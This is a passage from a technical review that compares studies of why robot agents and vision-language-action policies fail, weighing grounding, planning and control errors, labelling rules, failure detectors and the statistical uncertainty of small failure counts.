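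### A second count on the same household tasks

Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026), in *RoboAgent*, reached a very different result on EB-ALFRED. They trained a small VLM (Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters) to break each task into simpler questions. Separate parts of the system suggest where to look, check whether the target is in the image, describe its state, choose actions and summarise what happened. The system completed 67.0% of the 300 tasks. Xu and colleagues examined all the failures themselves, 99 by this success rate, and traced about half of them to visual grounding.

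It helps to convert both studies to failures per 100 tasks, because the two systems did not fail equally often.

| Out of 100 EB-ALFRED tasks | GPT-4o | RoboAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 56 | 67 |
| Perception or visual grounding failures | 2 | 17 |
| Reasoning, planning or instruction-reading failures | 42 | 7 |
| Control failures | no category | 6 |
| Ambiguous instructions | no category | 3 |

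RoboAgent was clearly the better planner, with 7 failures in the third row against GPT-4o's 42. Having fewer planning failures should raise the share of failures due to grounding, but not their number. If GPT-4o's planning had improved until its 2 perception failures made up half of its failures, it would have succeeded in about 96% of tasks. RoboAgent succeeded in 67% and had nearly ten times as many grounding failures as GPT-4o.

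Better planning could also reveal grounding errors that planning failures had hidden. A robot whose plan goes wrong at step 3 never reaches the object it would have misidentified at step 10. To account for the whole difference, about 15 of GPT-4o's 42 reasoning and planning failures per 100 tasks would have to hide a grounding error. That seems too many, because grounding errors that common should have appeared more often in episodes with sound plans.

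#### Different categories

The two studies also define their labels differently. In RoboAgent, "visual grounding" errors include both failing to recognise an object in view, often because it is small or partly hidden, and misunderstanding the words that describe it, which need not involve vision. For example, the system may not realise that an instruction about a place to keep food fresh refers to the refrigerator. RoboAgent did worst on the group of tasks that require this sort of common sense (48%) and much better on those that describe an object's appearance (78%), so misunderstood wording may have caused a good part of its grounding failures.

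Under the scheme of Yang and colleagues, a misunderstood description could count as a reasoning error. If it led the model to name the wrong object and attempt something impossible, it could count as an invalid action, which is a type of planning error. Invalid actions made up 22% of GPT-4o's household failures, and reasoning errors other than poor reflection and early stopping made up about 11%. If all of these had started with a misidentified object, the grounding share would rise from 4% to its upper limit of 37%, or 16 failures per 100 tasks, compared with RoboAgent's 17.

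The true figure must be lower, because impossible actions also include trying to put something in a closed cabinet, which a robot can do even when it has identified the cabinet correctly. Still, the calculation shows that different definitions alone could explain much of the disagreement.

About a quarter of RoboAgent's failures fell into categories that the other scheme lacks. In some, the robot stood next to an object but the simulator would not let it interact. In others, the instruction was unclear, as when the robot fetched a soap bottle but the benchmark required a spray bottle. GPT-4o was tested on the same benchmark and probably met some of the same faults, which the people labelling its failures would have had to record as perception, reasoning or planning errors.

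#### Different demands on vision

RoboAgent's design also gave it more opportunities to fail at perception. GPT-4o could give commands to find an apple and then pick it up without ever recognising the apple. RoboAgent checks the image after each move and looks elsewhere if it does not recognise the apple in front of it. The simulator doesn't require this check, and Xu and colleagues relaxed it when testing on EB-Habitat, where many objects were unfamiliar. There, the system automatically treated an object as found if its name was on the benchmark's list, which compensated for its weak recognition.

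Results from ALFWorld, a related benchmark, show how much these demands matter. ALFWorld uses the same kind of simulated homes as EB-ALFRED, but the robot can only travel to furniture and large containers, so it has to spot small objects itself. Its text version replaces the images with a correct list of the objects in view and reports the outcome of each action.

| Success rate on ALFWorld (%) | Images | Correct text |
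|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.0 | 83.6 |
| RoboAgent | 77.6 | 94.0 |

The GPT-4o figures come from earlier papers, which may have used different prompts for the two versions, but a 60-point gap is hard to explain by prompts alone. GPT-4o has almost no perception failures on EB-ALFRED, yet it seems to have a severe perception problem on a benchmark that makes it search for objects. The 4% therefore reflects the "find" command more than GPT-4o's perception.

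RoboAgent succeeded on 22 more of the 134 tasks in the text version than with images. Xu and colleagues read its 30 failures with images and attributed only 13 to object recognition and 6 to running out of time while searching. The text probably helped with both, since a robot that recognises objects reliably also wastes fewer moves.

A better planner explains part of the rise in the share of grounding failures but little of the rise in their number. The wider category and the compulsory visual check are more likely explanations, and a 3-billion-parameter model may also have weaker vision than GPT-4o. Rerunning RoboAgent on the 300 tasks with a perfect object-finder would settle much of this. Xu and colleagues had already built one from the simulator's own labels to check their training data.

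### When the planner almost never fails

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* and *OntoPlan* show that the planner's design can greatly change these percentages. Both use a search program that produces only valid sequences of actions, so few planning errors can occur.

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, a VLM first explores a simulated home and records the facts the task requires. A language model and a search program then plan from those facts. The paper tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld. The published rates work out to 36 failures in 1,002 episodes. In 32 of the failures, the recorded facts were wrong or incomplete. In the other 4, all with the smallest model, the search ran out of time or steps.

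Grounding errors caused 89% of this system's failures and 4% of GPT-4o's on EB-ALFRED, but they occurred in only 3 of every 100 tasks for this system and 2 of every 100 for GPT-4o. Comparing only the shares of failures would make it look as if this system had a serious perception problem and GPT-4o had none. The per-task rates don't show which system has better perception either, because the tasks differ.

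The system in *OntoPlan* has no perception component and instead receives a complete and correct description of a building. It failed 17 of 150 tasks.

| Cause of failure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Linked a phrase to the wrong object or place | 13 |
| Left out part of the goal | 2 |
| Left out a restriction, such as avoiding a corridor | 1 |
| Produced no valid goal | 1 |

In one of the 13 cases, the system took "the study" to mean a bedroom rather than the home office. These grounding errors do not depend on the camera. Their labels are also easier to check than most, because they come from comparing the goal the system wrote with the benchmark's goal, which requires little interpretation.

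The paper also tested a version that replaced the search program with a single request to a language model to write the whole plan. Success fell from 89% to 31%, and failures rose from 17 to 103. If the same 13 tasks still contained a misread phrase, the share of failures attributed to grounding fell from 76% to about 13%, although the system's ability to link phrases to objects had not changed.

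### The last event and the first error

The labelling rule can affect how failures are classified as much as the planner does. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* also tested Qwen3.5 without the search program, choosing one action at a time from the camera image. Software labelled an episode a "grounding" failure if it ended because the model made too many requests that the simulator could not carry out. Other episodes ended when the model reached the step limit or declared the task finished.

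| Largest model, acting directly | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 134 |
| Failed episodes | 75 | 98 |
| Failed episodes with at least one failed action | 36 | 75 |
| Failed episodes that ended as "grounding" failures | 1 | 20 |

In VirtualHome, 36 of the failed episodes, nearly half, contained an action that the simulator rejected or could not match to an object, but only one episode ended for that reason. In the others, the model continued until it ran out of steps. Some of these actions may have been harmless, so 36 is too high a count of the failures they caused, and 1 is probably too low.

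The paper describes its rule as assigning each failure to the earliest cause, but for these direct policies its percentages almost match the counts of how episodes ended. In ALFWorld, for example, it reports grounding failures in 39.8% of tasks, averaged over the three model sizes, while the software's records give 40.0%. The figures for direct policies are therefore better read as describing how episodes ended.

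This taxonomy also uses "grounding" more broadly than it is used elsewhere, to include actions whose preconditions did not hold, such as trying to take an object out of a closed fridge. By this report's definitions, a model that knew the fridge was closed and tried anyway made a planning error. The final count combines such cases with those in which the model failed to see that the door was shut.

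A single label per episode also leaves out recovery. In VirtualHome, the smallest model repeated the same request after 74.5% of its failed actions, while the largest did so after 8.3%. The smallest model completed 5% of the tasks in which an action failed, and the largest completed 38%. The two models thus differ partly in how they respond to an error, whatever kind of error it was.

### Physical robots and tasks that isolate an ability

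The failures discussed so far all happened in simulators or in symbolic models of buildings. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) tested a physical robot arm on 30 tabletop tasks, with five trials of each. It grouped the tasks by the ability each one requires, so that a failure would show which ability was missing without anyone having to interpret a log.

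The study compared three systems. The first was π0.5, a VLA that received the whole instruction. The second was TiPToP, a modular system that identifies the objects, computes a grasp and a path, and carries out the plan without checking whether it is working. The third was Pigey, in which a VLM can call either a version of TiPToP's grasp planner or π0.5 for each step, then looks at the result and tries again if the step failed.

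| Success rate on the physical arm (%) | Trials | π0.5 | TiPToP | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 20 | 95 | 80 | 100 |
| World knowledge | 20 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Conditional logic | 20 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 20 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Spatial reasoning | 20 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| Obstacles and safety | 20 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Recovery from errors | 20 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
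| Long-term memory | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Galanti and colleagues conclude that π0.5's main weaknesses were interpreting instructions, breaking them into steps, remembering and recovering, rather than moving the arm. Its 95% score on simple tasks is good evidence that control was not the main problem. But the names of the task groups don't reliably indicate the kind of error. In one "world knowledge" task, the robot is asked for something a child would sleep with. The plan is as simple as in the control tasks, with one object to pick up and one place to put it. The robot has to work out that the phrase refers to the doll, so picking up the glue instead would be a grounding error.

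TiPToP's results support this reading. It succeeded in 90% of the world-knowledge trials without checking its work or revising its plan, so a better link between words and objects was nearly enough. Galanti and colleagues observed that π0.5 made almost the same movement in a given scene whatever they asked for. In the multi-step group, however, TiPToP's success rate fell to 25%. Those tasks involve counting, ordering and conditions such as whether a cup is already full, so planning errors are a more plausible explanation for the failures.

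The comparison between π0.5 and Pigey can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Pigey also has a second way of grasping objects and a detector that labels them. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark, Pigey raised the average success rate from 12.8% to 53.3%, but some of that gain may likewise come from its extra controllers rather than from reasoning.

### How little a few failures establish

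Pigey failed only 4 of its 150 physical trials. The physical robot at the end of the previous section also had four failures, but in only ten tasks, and all ten of its plans were successful. Its success rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 83%. Suppose an engineer watches the recordings and finds that all four failures were control errors. This would happen one time in 16 even if only half of the robot's failures in the long run were control errors.

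| Failures with the given cause | Observed share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 30% to 95% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 51% to 100% |
| 13 of 17 (OntoPlan, wrong object or place) | 76% | 53% to 90% |
| 13 of 30 (RoboAgent on ALFWorld, object recognition) | 43% | 27% to 61% |
| 51 of 99 (RoboAgent on EB-ALFRED, visual grounding) | 52% | 42% to 61% |

Finding three control errors in four failures is almost as likely for a robot whose failures mostly have other causes as for one whose failures are nearly always control errors. Even 30 failures are too few to show whether object recognition causes most of RoboAgent's failures on ALFWorld.

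These intervals also assume that the failures are independent, which is often untrue. Six of the 13 grounding errors in *OntoPlan* came from one of its five buildings, perhaps because that building had several rooms or objects that fit the same description. The share could have been quite different with other buildings, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. In the memory group of Galanti and colleagues, the ten trials are two tasks repeated five times each, so ten successes are much weaker evidence about memory in general than about those two tasks. None of the intervals account for mistakes in the labels.

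An empty category is weak evidence that the error never occurs. If a labeller reads 60 failures and finds none in which the robot overlooked a person, such cases could still make up about 5% of the robot's failures. The rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n when a sample of n contains no cases.

A team needs about 96 failures to estimate a share near one half to within 10 percentage points, and about 384 to estimate it to within 5 points. Collecting that many failures takes longer with a better robot. At Pigey's failure rate, 96 failures would require about 3,600 trials. At three minutes per trial, that would be 180 hours of robot time, plus the time to label the failures.

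## Automatic classification of failures

Software can label thousands of failed episodes in the time a person needs to label a few dozen. In a simulator, it can apply fixed rules to the log, which records the true position of every object. Without such a log, a vision-language model (VLM) can label the cause from a recording. The rules always give the same label for the same log, but someone has to choose their order and thresholds. A VLM doesn't need these rules, but it has to correctly recognize what happened in the recording.

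### Fixed rules over simulator logs

Li and colleagues used fixed rules to classify failures in *HumanCLAW*, in which a VLM steers a simulated body through a house one short movement at a time. Each episode requires finding an object of a given type, stopping within 20 cm of it and, if it is a bed, couch or toilet, sitting on it. Nine VLMs each attempted 1,218 episodes. The published counts imply about 9,700 failures, nearly 90 times the 110 that Yang and colleagues analysed for GPT-4o.

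A target counts as found if it covers at least 100 pixels of the 512 × 512 image at some step and the model's output identifies it as visible. If this never happens, the software applies the first of the following rules that matches.

| Label | Rule | Share of failures to find (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In view but not seen | Target covered 100 pixels at some step, but the model never reported it | 23 |
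| Near but not in view | Body came within 1.5 m, but the target never covered 100 pixels | 10 |
| Too far | Nearest target was more than 20 m from the start | 6 |
| Jammed without noticing | At least 8 movement commands in a row with almost no movement | 9 |
| Ineffective actions | Body stayed inside a 2 m box for at least 25 steps | 12 |
| Gave up midway | Body more than halved its distance to the target, then retreated | 3 |
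| Ineffective exploration | All other cases | 38 |

Only the first label clearly describes a grounding error. Li and colleagues conclude that perception is not the bottleneck, because in most of these episodes the target never came into view. However, the first label's share of failures to find the target varies by model. Calculated from the published success rates, it is 14% for Gemini 3.1 and 34% for Claude 4.8.

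The models found the target in 5,473 episodes but failed to reach it and stop in 3,706 of them. A second list of rules covers these failures.

| Label | Rule | Share of failures to reach (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived without noticing | Body came within 20 cm, but the model never stopped | 20 |
| Stopped too far away | Model stopped, but the body never came within 20 cm | 30 |
| Found too late | Target first appeared after step 70 of 100 | under 1 |
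| Jammed without noticing | Target in the last image, after at least 8 commands in a row with almost no movement | 14 |
| Ineffective actions | Target in the last image; body moved freely but never arrived | 10 |
| Hallucinated target | Target covered under 100 pixels of the last image, but the model still reported it | 9 |
| Lost target | Target out of view at the end, and the model no longer reported it | 16 |

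In another 513 episodes, the model stopped at the right seat but failed to sit on it. It sat down on empty air in 58% of these, sat on the wrong thing in 14%, moved off the seat again in 9% and never tried to sit in 19%.

### Errors about the robot's own body

Stopping too far away is a grounding error by the definitions used here if the model misjudged the distance. Arriving without noticing is harder to classify. The model may have recognised the couch and chosen a step that would have been sensible if the robot were still a metre away. Its mistake was about the robot's position, which the input may not have revealed, since the model receives images and text but no touch or posture signals. Li and colleagues accept that the cause could be a missing input rather than a missing ability. In that case, a contact sensor might help more than a better detector or planner.

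The label "arrived without noticing" also covers some behaviour that is not clearly wrong. The instruction tells the model to reach the object "with zero distance", so a model that keeps walking when it is 15 cm away is arguably following the instruction. The published rates also imply that in about 70 episodes the robot sat on the right seat at some point but still counts as having failed to find or reach it. Most of these episodes probably carry this label, because sitting down does not count as stopping.

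Sitting on empty air is also hard to classify. Li and colleagues attribute it to poor body awareness, but the model could also have failed to plan the step of turning its back to the seat, which is a planning error. One of their experiments suggests that planning matters for sitting. When they stopped asking the model to set an intermediate objective, it found and reached targets about as often as before, but successful sits fell from 10 in 53 episodes to none.

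### How order and thresholds change the shares

The rule for an unseen target comes first in the list, so 23% is its highest possible share under any order. If it came last, an episode in which the model overlooked the couch and later got jammed would count as jammed. The rule for a hallucinated target comes sixth, so its 9% is a minimum. Putting it first could raise its share to as much as 60%, because a model that stopped too far away, or never noticed its arrival, may also have reported a target that was not in view. The true overlap is probably much smaller, but it can't be calculated from the shares alone.

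The threshold of 100 pixels is low. It equals a 10 × 10 patch, or about 1/2,600 of the image, and the object has to reach it in only one frame. An episode could therefore count as a perception failure because the corner of a couch was briefly visible through a doorway. A threshold of 1,000 pixels would move some of these episodes to "ineffective exploration", but it would also classify some correct reports of a small, distant couch in the last image as hallucinations, the other kind of perception error.

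The distance threshold matters at least as much. Li and colleagues also report success rates with a 1 m threshold, which adds about 540 successes. Under the 20 cm rule, nearly all of these episodes would be among the roughly 1,100 labelled "stopped too far away". So up to half of these apparent misjudgements of distance were stops within a metre of the target.

### Training a detector on manufactured failures

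Recordings of real failures are scarce, so *Guardian* creates failures from successful demonstrations. To add an error to a plan, a language model replaces one object, target place or state, or a program swaps, deletes or inserts steps. To make a movement fail in simulation, the software leaves the gripper open, shifts the grasp, or makes the robot take the wrong object or put the right one in the wrong place. The software can't change the movements in real recordings, so it rewrites the instruction to no longer match the images, or replaces the final image with the first to make the scene appear unchanged.

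The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM on these examples to judge whether a plan or a single step is correct. It receives an image of the scene with each plan, and images from before and after with each step. These are its detection rates on four test sets in which most failures are manufactured.

| Type of failure | Detected in plans (%) | Detected in execution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 63 | 85 |
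| Wrong state or placement | 90 | 61 |
| Wrong order | 88 | – |
| Missing step | 86 | – |
| Contradictory steps | 100 | – |
| Gripper not closed | – | 86 |
| Imprecise grasp or push | – | 89 |
| No progress | – | 96 |
| All failures | 85 | 76 |

A failure counts as detected if the model rejects the plan or step, whatever reason it gives, so these rates do not measure whether the model identifies the cause. The user decides whether to check planning or execution, so the split between the two isn't a diagnosis either. Perception has no category of its own, so a misidentified object counts as a planning or execution failure instead of a grounding error.

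The uneven detection rates would also distort a count of failures. Given 100 plans with a wrong object and 100 with a wrong order, the detector would catch 63 of the first group and 88 of the second, so wrong objects would seem to account for 42% of the failures instead of half.

The evidence that this training carries over to natural failures is mixed. For one test set, the researchers ran a real robot arm and labelled each step by hand, but manufactured the faulty plans as before. The trained detector scored 77% on the natural execution examples, the same as GPT-4o, and 89% on the manufactured plans, compared with GPT-4o's 85%. On RoboVQA, a separate set of real recordings, the detector scored 85% and GPT-4o scored 79%.

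*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is a broader test with less encouraging results. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, and 75% of the failures occurred naturally. The best of 13 detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from.

A detector can still be useful without identifying the cause of a failure. When *Guardian*'s detector checked a real robot arm's plans and steps and allowed up to three retries, successful episodes rose from 43 to 82 out of 120. Half of the episodes included a deliberate disturbance, such as someone moving an object.

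### Asking a model what went wrong

*FAER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs can describe failures as well as detect them. It inserted three kinds of failure into simulated household tasks: the character drops an object, fails to grasp it, or looks for it in the wrong place. Models had to answer whether anything unexpected had happened, what type of failure it was, what exactly had happened, and what to do next. The answer about what exactly had happened had to name an action and usually an object, such as a failed grab of an apple.

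| Accuracy (%) | Input | Detection | Type | Description | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 images | 71 | 75 | 60 | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 images | 71 | 81 | 44 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4 images | 62 | 67 | 36 | 63 |
| InternVL3-8B | Video | 51 | 50 | 22 | 43 |

Half of the test samples contained no failure, so a score of 50% on detection is no better than chance. Many models hardly ever reported a failure. The video result is poor, but Song and colleagues gave video only to small open models, so we can infer little from it about what a leading model could do with video.

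The scores for later questions partly reflect reasoning from text. In a separate test, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answers to the earlier questions. Without images, it still named the failure type correctly 84% of the time, compared with 88% with images, and chose the right next action almost every time. Detection depended much more on images, and its score fell from 71% to 54% without them.

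Even if GPT-4o labelled every failure correctly, the labels would not separate grounding errors from planning errors. The label "find failed" applies both when a robot doesn't recognise a mug and when it searches the wrong room for it. GPT-4o also often chose this label for other kinds of failure, so a count based on its answers would overstate the number of failed searches.

Newer models still make many mistakes. In *F4R* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.6-Terra, named the correct cause in 65% of cases on ViFailback, a benchmark of real manipulation failures. Claude models often blamed the gripper's pose when the real cause was the gripper's state or the task plan. A tally based on such answers would count planning errors as control errors.

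Free-text explanations are harder to grade. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) notes that researchers often score them by similarity to a reference text or ask a language model to judge them. "The robot missed the mug because it misjudged the depth" and "the robot missed the mug because the gripper slipped" share most of their words but describe failures that require different repairs.

### Failures in learned simulators

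A learned simulator, or world model, generates video of what would happen after each robot action. Engineers can use it to compare robot policies without a physical robot, but they can diagnose failures from the video only if the policies fail there as they do in reality. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven learned simulators with RoboTwin, a conventional simulator for two-armed robots. They ran each of five policies for 50 episodes on each of 20 tasks. For each task, they calculated the correlation between the policies' results in each learned simulator and in RoboTwin, then averaged the correlations over tasks. They also repeated the RoboTwin runs to see how well the results reproduced.

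| Correlation with the original RoboTwin runs | Success rate | Planning failures | Execution failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated RoboTwin runs | 0.942 | 0.796 | 0.831 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.456 | 0.348 |
| GE-Sim | 0.260 | 0.336 | 0.142 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 0.353 | −0.086 |

DW05 had the highest correlation for success rates but lower correlations for both types of failure. Part of that drop is noise, since even repeated runs agree less on failure types. DW05's correlations were 63% of the repeated runs' correlations for success, 57% for planning failures and 42% for execution failures, so the shortfall is clearest for execution failures. The pattern did not hold for GE-Sim and A2World, where planning failures correlated better than success rates. A correlation across five policies is imprecise, even after averaging over 20 tasks.

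The simulators also got the frequency of each failure type wrong, by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 6 points between repeated runs. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of RoboTwin episodes and failed at placing in 16%. In the learned simulator DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would work on placing when the main problem was grasping.

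Zhang and colleagues used two VLMs to judge whether each generated episode succeeded, with an expert settling disagreements, but human experts labelled the failure types. These labels describe visible behaviour, and reaching for the wrong target counts as a planning failure. As with *Guardian*, this would include cases where the robot misidentified the target.

A simulator trained for one narrow job may be more faithful. Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, trained one on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table. Annotators who did not know which videos were real classified each failure as a failure to follow the instruction, to lift or to place. The simulator matched the real outcome more often than three others, including versions of two simulators that Zhang and colleagues tested. But all the training data came from one scene with 12 kinds of object.

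### Diagnosing perception errors with weak perception

A VLM that diagnoses a robot's perception has to perceive the scene more accurately than the robot did. *Guardian*'s detector writes out its reasoning before each answer, and an annotator examined this reasoning in 300 examples from three sets of real recordings to find the first mistake behind each wrong answer. In 68% to 93% of the wrong answers, depending on the set, that mistake was a misdescription of the images. The exact percentages are uncertain because the detector's usual accuracy implies only 15 to 20 wrong answers per set, but perception was the more common problem in all three.

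Song and colleagues' results also suggest that poor vision limits diagnosis. Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, detected failures with 74% accuracy when given the simulator's true description of the scene, compared with 62% for the related Qwen2.5-VL-72B using images. These are different models, so the gap is not purely due to perception. Even with true descriptions, accuracy on failed grasps was 49%, about chance.

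Weak perception in the diagnosing model would also bias the diagnosis towards planning errors. Suppose a robot overlooks a white mug on a white counter and searches the cupboards. If the diagnosing model overlooks the mug too, the robot's description of the scene looks correct and the search looks like a bad plan. With equal numbers of grounding and planning errors, a diagnoser that recognises 70% of the grounding errors and calls the rest planning errors would report a grounding share of 35%. If it tends to miss the same things as the robot and recognises only 40%, the reported share would be 20%. Using the same model to run the robot and diagnose its failures is therefore risky.

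The diagnoser has some advantages. It is given the fact that the task failed, can spend longer processing the images and may have more cameras. In *Guardian*, extra camera views raised the accuracy of execution checks from 72% to 83%. In a simulator, the diagnoser can also compare the robot's description with the true list of objects, so it doesn't need to find the mug in the images.

Engineers can measure the remaining bias by planting errors whose cause they know. If the diagnoser recognises a fraction s of planted grounding errors and wrongly applies that label to a fraction f of other failures, the earlier formula for labelling mistakes can be reversed:

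true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.7, f = 0.05 and a reported share of 35%, the estimate is 46%. The correction works only if the diagnoser handles planted and natural errors equally well, which the *FailBench* results give some reason to doubt. *F4R* instead tests a VLM's diagnosis in simulation and, as a fallback, varies conditions broadly rather than relying on one suspected cause.

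## Robot policies with no separate perception module

Nearly all the methods described so far depend on a readable intermediate output, such as an object list, a depth estimate or a plan. A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually has none. It converts its inputs into movements through internal numerical values, and an engineer can't look up which of them stand for "mug" or "step 2". If the robot picks up the kettle instead of the mug, the log contains no false statement to correct. CanTest would have no faulty output to replace, and an oracle comparison would have nowhere to insert the true object list.

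Because these policies have no separate perception output to check, researchers measure behaviour. They record which object the gripper approaches, touches or moves, and they change the instruction or the scene to see whether the movement changes as it should. Some also copy a policy's internal state from one task into another, or put a perception module in front of the policy whose output they can check.

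### Whether the gripper goes to the right object

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks in which a robot arm puts one object on or in another, such as a carrot on a plate. Some tasks use objects that were not in the robot's training data, some reword the instruction, and some add irrelevant objects. Each episode is scored on intention, grasping the correct object, and completing the task. Intention counts as correct if the gripper comes within 5 cm of the correct object at any moment in the episode.

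| Average over INT-ACT (%) | Intention | Grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned from the released robot model | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| π0, trained only on the benchmark's robot data | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
| Magma | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Octo Base, an older policy not built on a VLM | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 |

π0 is the predecessor of π0.5. In 100 average episodes, the fine-tuned version never got near the object in about 16, got near without grasping it in 30, and grasped it without finishing in 24. Fang and colleagues conclude that these policies inherit a good sense of what to do from the VLMs they are built on, but fail to carry it out. In the terms used here, most of the failures would be control errors.

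The intention score is too generous to support that conclusion by itself. The original scenes contain only the object to pick up and the place to put it, so a robot that reaches for the only object it can lift gets full credit even if the instruction had no effect. The gripper also has to be near the object for only a single frame, which can happen by accident. On the original tasks, Octo Base came near the right object in 75% of episodes and completed the task in 8%. The score also ignores the destination, so a robot that puts the carrot on the wrong dish is still credited with the correct intention. The score can also be too strict, because a robot that aims at the right object but misjudges its position by 6 cm gets no credit.

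Tasks with irrelevant objects are a fairer test. The fine-tuned π0 averaged 82.9% for intention on these, scoring 97% to 100% on five tasks and 1.4% on the sixth. In the sixth task, the robot had to pick up a carton of orange juice with an orange nearby, and it moved a wrong object in 78% of episodes. Without the orange, it had approached the carton 88% of the time.

On five tasks with indirect wording, adding irrelevant objects lowered intention from about 87% to 38.9%. In one of them, the instruction asked for a rabbit's favourite vegetable, and the scene contained a toy rabbit as well as the carrot. The robot approached the carrot in 33% of episodes and moved a wrong object in 51%. Two of the other tasks again involved orange juice, and excluding them would raise the average to 56%. In both the rabbit and orange juice examples, the scene contained something that the instruction mentioned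 but did not ask for. These results are therefore better evidence about the effect of misleading words than about the effect of clutter in general.

These are grounding errors by any reasonable definition. The VLM inside π0 apparently had the information needed to avoid some of them, because it identified the carrot when the researchers showed it the rabbit scene and asked a direct question. Answering a question is easier than choosing a movement, but the result suggests that training on robot data had either weakened the link between words and objects or left it unused.

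#### Grasps that depend on the wording

The grasp failures are harder to classify than they look. In one task, the robot must put a spoon on a towel. The spoon, the arm and the arrangements stayed the same when the instruction was changed to describe the spoon by its appearance instead of naming it. The fine-tuned π0 still came near the spoon in 92% of episodes, compared with 96% before, but its grasp rate fell from 67% to 15% and its success rate from 46% to 6%.

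By the counterfactual test, these failures come from how the policy linked the words to the scene, since about half of all the episodes would have had a successful grasp if the instruction had said "spoon". A labeller working from video would call most of these failures control errors, because they would look like clumsy grasps. Fang and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed only the destination. In some cases the grasp rate changed by up to 40%, although the object to grasp was the same. The 30 episodes in 100 in which π0 got near the object without grasping it therefore can't all count as control errors.

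### Doing the usual task instead of the requested one

A stricter test is to request an object that the policy would not have chosen by default. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the INT-ACT team, did this in LIBERO-CF. LIBERO-CF uses scenes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks widely used to train and test VLAs, with feasible instructions that the policies had rarely or never practised in those scenes. In some tasks, the requested object had only been part of the background.

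Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69% of episodes on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, compared with 97% when it had the instruction. The figures were 52% and 97% for π0.5, and 19% and 94% for π0. A high success rate on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows language, because a policy can often infer the task from the scene alone. On the ten tasks that share a single scene, where this is impossible, the best policy succeeded in only 10.2% of episodes without the instruction.

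The researchers scored grounding on the new instructions by whether the gripper touched the requested object. They also recorded how often the policy carried out the task it had been trained on in that scene.

| Average over LIBERO-CF (%) | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched usual object | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
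| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

π0.5 completed the wrong task more than four times as often as the right one. An engineer who saw only its 13.2% success rate might suspect the arm, but the arm was working well enough to finish a task in most episodes. Touch is a somewhat better measure than nearness, and scoring the usual object alongside the requested one gives a standard of comparison that INT-ACT lacks. It can still be accidental. On some tasks the two touch rates add up to more than 100%, so the gripper must sometimes have touched both objects.

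Fang and colleagues then removed the usual object from 15 of the scenes and repeated the instructions. Averaged over the three policies, the share of episodes in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39% to 64%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. At least some of the failures therefore occurred because the usual object drew the policies away from the requested one, not because they lacked skill. Part of the rise may have occurred because a policy that ignores the instruction is more likely to reach the right object when there are fewer objects in the scene. Running the emptier scenes without any instruction would show how much of the rise this explains.

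They also tried to strengthen the effect of language while the policy runs. At each step the method computes one movement with the instruction, a_with, and one without it, a_without, and then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1, the robot behaves as usual. With ω = 1.5 and a separately trained vision-only model supplying a_without, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46% of episodes instead of 31%, and success rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. So the instruction was affecting the movement, but too weakly. However, completions of the usual task fell by 25 points while completions of the requested task rose by less than 9, so in many episodes the robot stopped doing the usual task but still failed to complete the requested one.

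### Changes that require a different movement

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 on LIBERO-PRO, which makes controlled changes to LIBERO tasks. The paper separates changes that leave the required movement the same, such as a paraphrase or a new colour, from changes that require a different movement, such as swapping two objects' positions. The table averages success rates over LIBERO-PRO's four groups of tasks, with 500 episodes per group for each type of change.

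| Success rate (%) | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 96 | 93 |
| Instruction paraphrased | 96 | 92 |
| Object's appearance changed | 87 | 77 |
| Positions exchanged | 27 | 1 |
| Different task requested | 26 | 20 |

Testing only paraphrases and new colours would suggest that both policies cope well with change, but a policy could pass these tests by repeating what it did in training. π0.5's average over all four changes is 59%, which doesn't show which kinds of change it handles.

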